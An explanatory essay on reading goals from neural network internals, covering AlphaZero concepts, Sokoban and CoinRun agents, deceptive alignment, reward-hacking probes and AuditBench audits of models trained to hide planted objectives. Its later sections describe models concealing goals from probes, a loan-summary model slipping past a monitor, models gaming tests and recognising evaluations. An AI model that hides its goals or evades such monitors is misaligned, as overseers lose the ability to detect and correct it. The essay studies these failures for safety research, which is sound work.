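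The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept in each round. They first attempted a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
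|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

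Another lesson, on valuing space over extra material, failed. A grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle.

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But that average implies a total gain of 11 puzzles, and any whole-puzzle changes that match this total and the counts above give a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. With that larger error, the gain would be significant at about p = 0.02 at best.

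The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The players may only have learned to expect strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge, or the second set may have been easier by chance. The study is stronger evidence that AlphaZero's late training contains ideas unfamiliar to strong players than that the players learned 8 specific concepts.

The method produces a direction and a set of examples, but it doesn't name the concept they represent. The researchers describe the concepts only loosely, for example as improving one's pieces while exploiting tactical weaknesses, and they concede that it isn't obvious what some of the examples have in common. The method also requires a search tree to supply better and worse plans, a large record of human play, and experts who can judge the result, and few other agents have all three.

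### Larger networks and more varied training

Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect all 96 channels of their Sokoban agent by hand. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder has 98,304 features, and it was trained on one layer of a language model with only 160 million weights. At a minute per feature, a person would need about 41 working weeks to look at them all. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, they used 32,768 features, which is 16 times fewer relative to the layer's width.

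Language models can label features automatically, and researchers can study only the features that changed most. Both shortcuts can miss a rare but important feature. Developers might instead train an agent to have readable internals, but rewarding it based on readings of its internals can make those readings less reliable.

Greater capability can also make networks easier to read. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form if, and only if, the training situations are varied enough. In a CoinRun agent, they found features that responded to coins, enemies and obstacles. When they edited the agent's weights to make it blind to particular hazards, it failed more often because of those hazards.

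To test the hypothesis, researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels. Agents trained on fewer levels had fewer features that people could interpret, and they also did worse on new levels. A plausible explanation is that an agent can memorise a few levels from accidental details, such as the shape of the background, but has to recognise enemies and platforms to cope with thousands. People judged which features were interpretable, and the experiment involved only one game, so it gives stronger support to the claim that diverse training produces interpretable features than to the claim that such features arise only with diverse training.

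Later findings are relevant to the hypothesis, although they don't come from a repeat of the test. The Sokoban agents trained on many different levels, and researchers could label most of the channels in one agent. Trinh and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on varied levels with the coin always in the same place. The hypothesis would predict that this agent has readable representations of obstacles but not of the coin, which fits their suspicion about the coin.

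The Heist agent is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that varied training produces readable features. Its mazes varied, yet the same channels were active for all four targets, and sparse autoencoders did not separate them. The keys always came in the same order, so the training may not have varied in the respect that mattered. But if any unreadable feature counts as a sign of too little variety, the hypothesis can't be falsified. A fairer test would specify the relevant kind of variety in advance. For example, researchers could train some Heist agents with the keys in a fixed order and others with the order shuffled, then check whether only the second group develops a separate feature for each key.

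## What internal readings could show about an agent's values

Suppose a developer gets past these difficulties and finds a state inside her agent that seems to encode the intended goal. She wants to conclude that the agent will keep pursuing that goal once people rely on it. Her conclusion depends on five claims:

1. The agent has a goal representation, rather than a set of habits that produce the same behaviour.
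2. The reading identifies the goal correctly.
3. The representation controls what the agent does.
4. It keeps that control in situations that nobody has tested.
5. It survives further training.

All five claims have to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure of her conclusion, she would have to be about 98% sure of each claim.

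### What each claim needs

To support the first claim, the developer needs an edit that redirects the agent and leaves its skills intact. Such edits only partly redirected the mouse, and the Craftax agent seemed to have only reflexes. If she finds no goal representation, she can't make the argument, but she hasn't shown that the agent is harmless. The Heist agent, for example, finished almost every level without a readable goal for each target.

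Checking that a reading is correct requires cases where researchers already know the answer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a test with a hidden automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. The researchers know the true state at every step, so they can train a linear probe to predict it from the agent's activations. They score the probe by

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

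where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If that guess is right 60% of the time and the probe is right 90% of the time, recovery is 0.75. An agent can make the probe's job easier by keeping the automaton in a few states, so the researchers also probe the network on random play. They then train the same kind of network directly on the true states, which shows how much it could represent if the reward taught it to.

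An automaton's state is not a goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer to reading one. Its six-layer transformer learned to predict goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The training data did not label the subgoals, but linear probes could read them from activations deep in the network. Near the output, the probes did worse on networks trained for more than 100,000 steps. However, these subgoals belonged to the behaviour the transformer was predicting, and a network can represent another agent's goal without having a goal of its own.

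Even a correct reading may pick up something that the agent ignores. For example, some language models encode value estimates but often fail to act on them. The third claim therefore requires an intervention like the ones Taufeeque and colleagues made in Sokoban. The automaton study also includes an intervention and compares it with a random edit of the same size.

No test can directly support a claim about untested situations, so the developer has to argue from how the network works. As a small example, researchers used their account of the Sokoban circuit to work out why the agent failed on large boards and how to improve it. But the developer also has to rule out that a different goal elsewhere in the network takes over in unfamiliar conditions.

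In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency, the ability to understand some chosen part of a network, from worst-case transparency, the ability to tell whether a property exists anywhere in it. Finding channels that track the cheese is an example of best-case transparency. It is far harder to show that nothing in the network would ever send the mouse after anything else, which requires worst-case transparency.

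With further training, the mouse in the open grid switched from the corner to the cheese after a long period of nearly constant regret. A reading therefore describes only the checkpoint it came from. Unless the developer freezes the weights, she has to repeat both the reading and the intervention after each round of training. Hubinger describes a stricter standard, robust-to-training transparency, which requires a tool to stay accurate even when developers train the agent on the tool's output. The probes that Fel and colleagues trained against failed this standard when the gradient passed through the probe's score.

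### Retargeting the search

If an agent stored its goal in a separate part of the network, a developer could replace the goal as well as read it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it "retargeting the search". He assumes that the AI has an internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. He also assumes that it has a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve many different goals. Developers would then take three steps:

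1. Find the AI's internal concept for the desired goal.
2. Find the search process.
3. Set the search process to pursue that concept.

Retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, in which a trained system pursues something other than the goal its developers trained it for. It would not solve the outer alignment problem of choosing a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth would not rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, even while the search was only partly formed. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* adds that human values may be hard to express in the agent's concepts.

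Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* questioned whether trained systems would have such a search process. One pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the outcome depends mostly on which plans it thinks of. If a mouse, out of habit, thinks only of routes to the corner, changing how it compares routes won't get it to the cheese. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search relies on specialised rules for judging which moves are likely to win. Someone who wanted Stockfish to maximise its number of pawns could keep the search but would need new rules.

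Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. He also argued that people must have something like a retargetable search, because they can take on very different tasks in a single job. The commenter who had pointed out the limit on computing accepted that an AI could be built around such a search and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But they still expected trained systems to be more specialised.

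So far, the evidence from small agents fits the sceptics' view better. *Searching for Goals* tested Wentworth's idea and found no long-term reasoning in the Craftax agent that could be retargeted. The Sokoban agent has a process that resembles search, but its routes start at boxes and targets because of the kernels that process the picture. Giving it a different aim would presumably mean rewriting those kernels, since nobody has found a separate setting for the aim. But Sokoban has only one aim, so storing it separately would not have helped the network. An agent trained on many different tasks would be a fairer test.

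### Reading the agent before it can conceal a goal

Hubinger is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model looks aligned because it is playing along with its training so it can pursue some other goal later. Such a model could pass behavioural tests and might also evade tools that read its activations, even without knowing how those tools work. For instance, it could adopt a policy of acting aligned until something very unusual happens. Hubinger compares this to a person learning to beat a lie detector.

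He therefore argues that the only realistic way to check such a model may be to understand how it developed. He calls this "training process transparency", which means knowing when and why a network's features emerge. In one early success, researchers discovered that transformer language models change abruptly during training when they form induction heads, components that complete repeated patterns.

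In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022), Hubinger suggests that some deceptive models may be so bad at hiding their deception that simple tools can detect it. Developers could then study the problem and perhaps switch to another kind of training. He doubts that they could train the deception away, because more training might make the model better at hiding it.

Developers could also look for a precursor, something a model needs before it can be deceptive. For example, if deceptive alignment requires planning far ahead, they could check that the model's planning horizon stays short. This only works if the model can't become deceptive without the precursor.

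*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward hacking in language models. It uses a fixed set of programming tasks with ready-made solutions throughout training. Each solution has two scores: R, the reward used in training, and R*, a better measure of whether it solves the task. Some solutions score at least 0.8 on both, while others score at least 0.8 on R but between 0.1 and 0.8 on R*. The set also includes hacks and ordinary failures. Probes track whether the model represents a solution as correct, whether it predicts that the solution will earn reward, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. If the model came to predict high reward for solutions it represented as incorrect, that could be a warning sign even before it wrote any hacks of its own.

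The main objection to relying on early readings is that an unwanted goal may form, or change, after the agent has learned to hide such goals. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. She can detect the goal only in checkpoints saved after it forms and before the agent can hide it.

| Unwanted goal forms | Agent can conceal it | Checkpoints that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 40,000 | Step 75,000 | 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000 |
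| Step 40,000 | Step 45,000 | 40,000 |
| Step 60,000 | Step 45,000 | None |

The case in the last row may be the most realistic one for language models. They learn about deception from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and Hubinger expects it would be very hard to keep them from learning that interpretability tools exist. A model could therefore already know how to hide a goal when that goal forms during reinforcement learning. Early readings would still provide a baseline, but they could not replace later ones.

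There may also be no deceptive plan to find in a model's activations. *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a model that is acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. Hubinger had already pointed out that a model does not need to plan its deception beforehand, just as a factory cleaning robot does not need a plan for what to do in a jungle. These views are compatible, because activations may reveal a model that is deceiving someone now without revealing one that would do so if it had the chance. Developers would therefore have to give each checkpoint an apparent opportunity to misbehave and read its activations then.

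### Tests with a known answer

In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work in progress, Garriga-Alonso described a plan to build toy models that contain a known reward and test whether probes can find it. Probes that passed could then be tried on more realistic models, and the findings would help in building better toy models. He could very easily see how his first toy models planned, but he came to regard them as unrealistic. He moved on to a Sokoban agent, whose network he expected to contain candidate plans and estimates of how good each one was. He did not report whether any probe had recovered a reward. Later work on an agent of this design found plans, but no evidence that the agent compares whole plans by their predicted value.

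Researchers have done larger tests of this kind on language models. In a 2025 test described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting its reward and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In another 2025 test, investigators could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their outputs alone.

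Human teams can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models to stop confessing to the behaviour, either by having them imitate answers that did not reveal it or by a method that also penalised confessions.

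The investigator could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another language model write varied text fragments for the target to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0% without reading activations. The table shows the average effect of five tools that read or changed activations, compared with chat alone.

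| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

Some of these failures came from the investigator rather than the tools. One model wrote programs that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The autoencoder was more helpful with a model that opposed AI regulation. The investigator identified that opposition in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the text-fragment tool.

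Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

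difference = average of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

This difference revealed the subject of the training. In the model trained on baking, it corresponded to words such as "culinary", even though the text was unrelated to food. When the researchers added the difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. A language-model investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

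The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to examples that all share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, although it sometimes weakened the planted trait. This may help explain why the AuditBench models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary, were harder to investigate than those trained on documents.

None of these models learned its planted behaviour through reinforcement learning. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning produced far fewer features specific to the trained model than supervised fine-tuning did. If an unwanted goal also developed diffusely, with few such features, success in finding planted behaviours would overstate the chance of finding that goal.

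The "known answer" is also in some doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. It is often unclear whether a model is more like the opossum or the poker player.

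One of their examples is a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. The researchers know what they rewarded, but not which of these the model learned. Planting a behaviour by fine-tuning leaves the same uncertainty about the model's beliefs and motives.

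### How much a clean reading should count

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that her agent has an unwanted goal. Her test detects such a goal with probability d and raises a false alarm with probability f. If the test finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | clean) = 0.2·(1 − d) / [0.2·(1 − d) + 0.8·(1 − f)]

With an assumed false-alarm rate of 10%, the result depends on the detection rate as follows.

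| Detection rate | Chance of an unwanted goal after a clean reading | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 22% | 17.8% | 35.5% |
| 47% | 12.8% | 54.0% |
| 95% | 1.4% | 70.4% |

The two middle rates come from AuditBench. The investigator succeeded in 22% of runs on the hardest group of models, averaged over all tools, and in 47% of runs on the easiest group with internal tools. At these rates, a clean reading should reassure the developer only a little. If an agent hides its goal so well that the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate, a clean reading provides no information.

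A detection rate measured on planted cases can therefore be badly misleading. If a test detects 95% of planted goals but only 47% of natural ones, the developer will believe the remaining risk is 1.4% when it is really 12.8%. Developers can't get the false-alarm rate from AuditBench either, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. False alarms could be common with some tools. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported misalignment they did not have.

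Reading more checkpoints helps less if the probe tends to make the same mistake at each one. Ten clean readings would reduce the risk from 20% to about 0.1% if they were independent and each had a 47% detection rate. But if the probe misses the goal for the same reason every time, perhaps because it reads the wrong layer, ten clean readings give no more evidence than one.

### Assurance, or one layer among several

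Some researchers expect internal evidence to give a kind of assurance that behavioural tests can't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers will have to see inside models much more clearly to deal with risks such as deception and power-seeking. Hubinger says he can feel good about humanity's chances only if powerful interpretability tools exist.

Their strongest argument is that a capable deceptive model would behave just like an honest one whenever it thought someone was watching. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes tests in which Anthropic's language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no misaligned behaviour, but had realised that it was being tested. More tests of the same kind would not have fixed this.

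Others see internal readings as one fallible safeguard among several. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that reliable lie detection could let developers find and fix alignment failures by trial and error, but that deploying an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection would still be risky. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding of a network can create false confidence, and want to combine evidence from inside models with evidence from their behaviour.

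Current results favour this more cautious view. In AuditBench, internal tools often failed to improve on chat, and researchers still can't fully explain even a small Sokoban agent. Hubinger's hopes depend on tools that don't exist yet, so these results don't refute him. He also considers worst-case transparency for deceptive models extremely difficult.

Using several safeguards does not guarantee safety either. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that layered defences are robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If a behavioural test and an internal reading each miss 10% of unwanted goals, together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same goals. Both could fail at once if a model recognises a test, because it would behave well and might also have no deceptive plan for a probe to detect.
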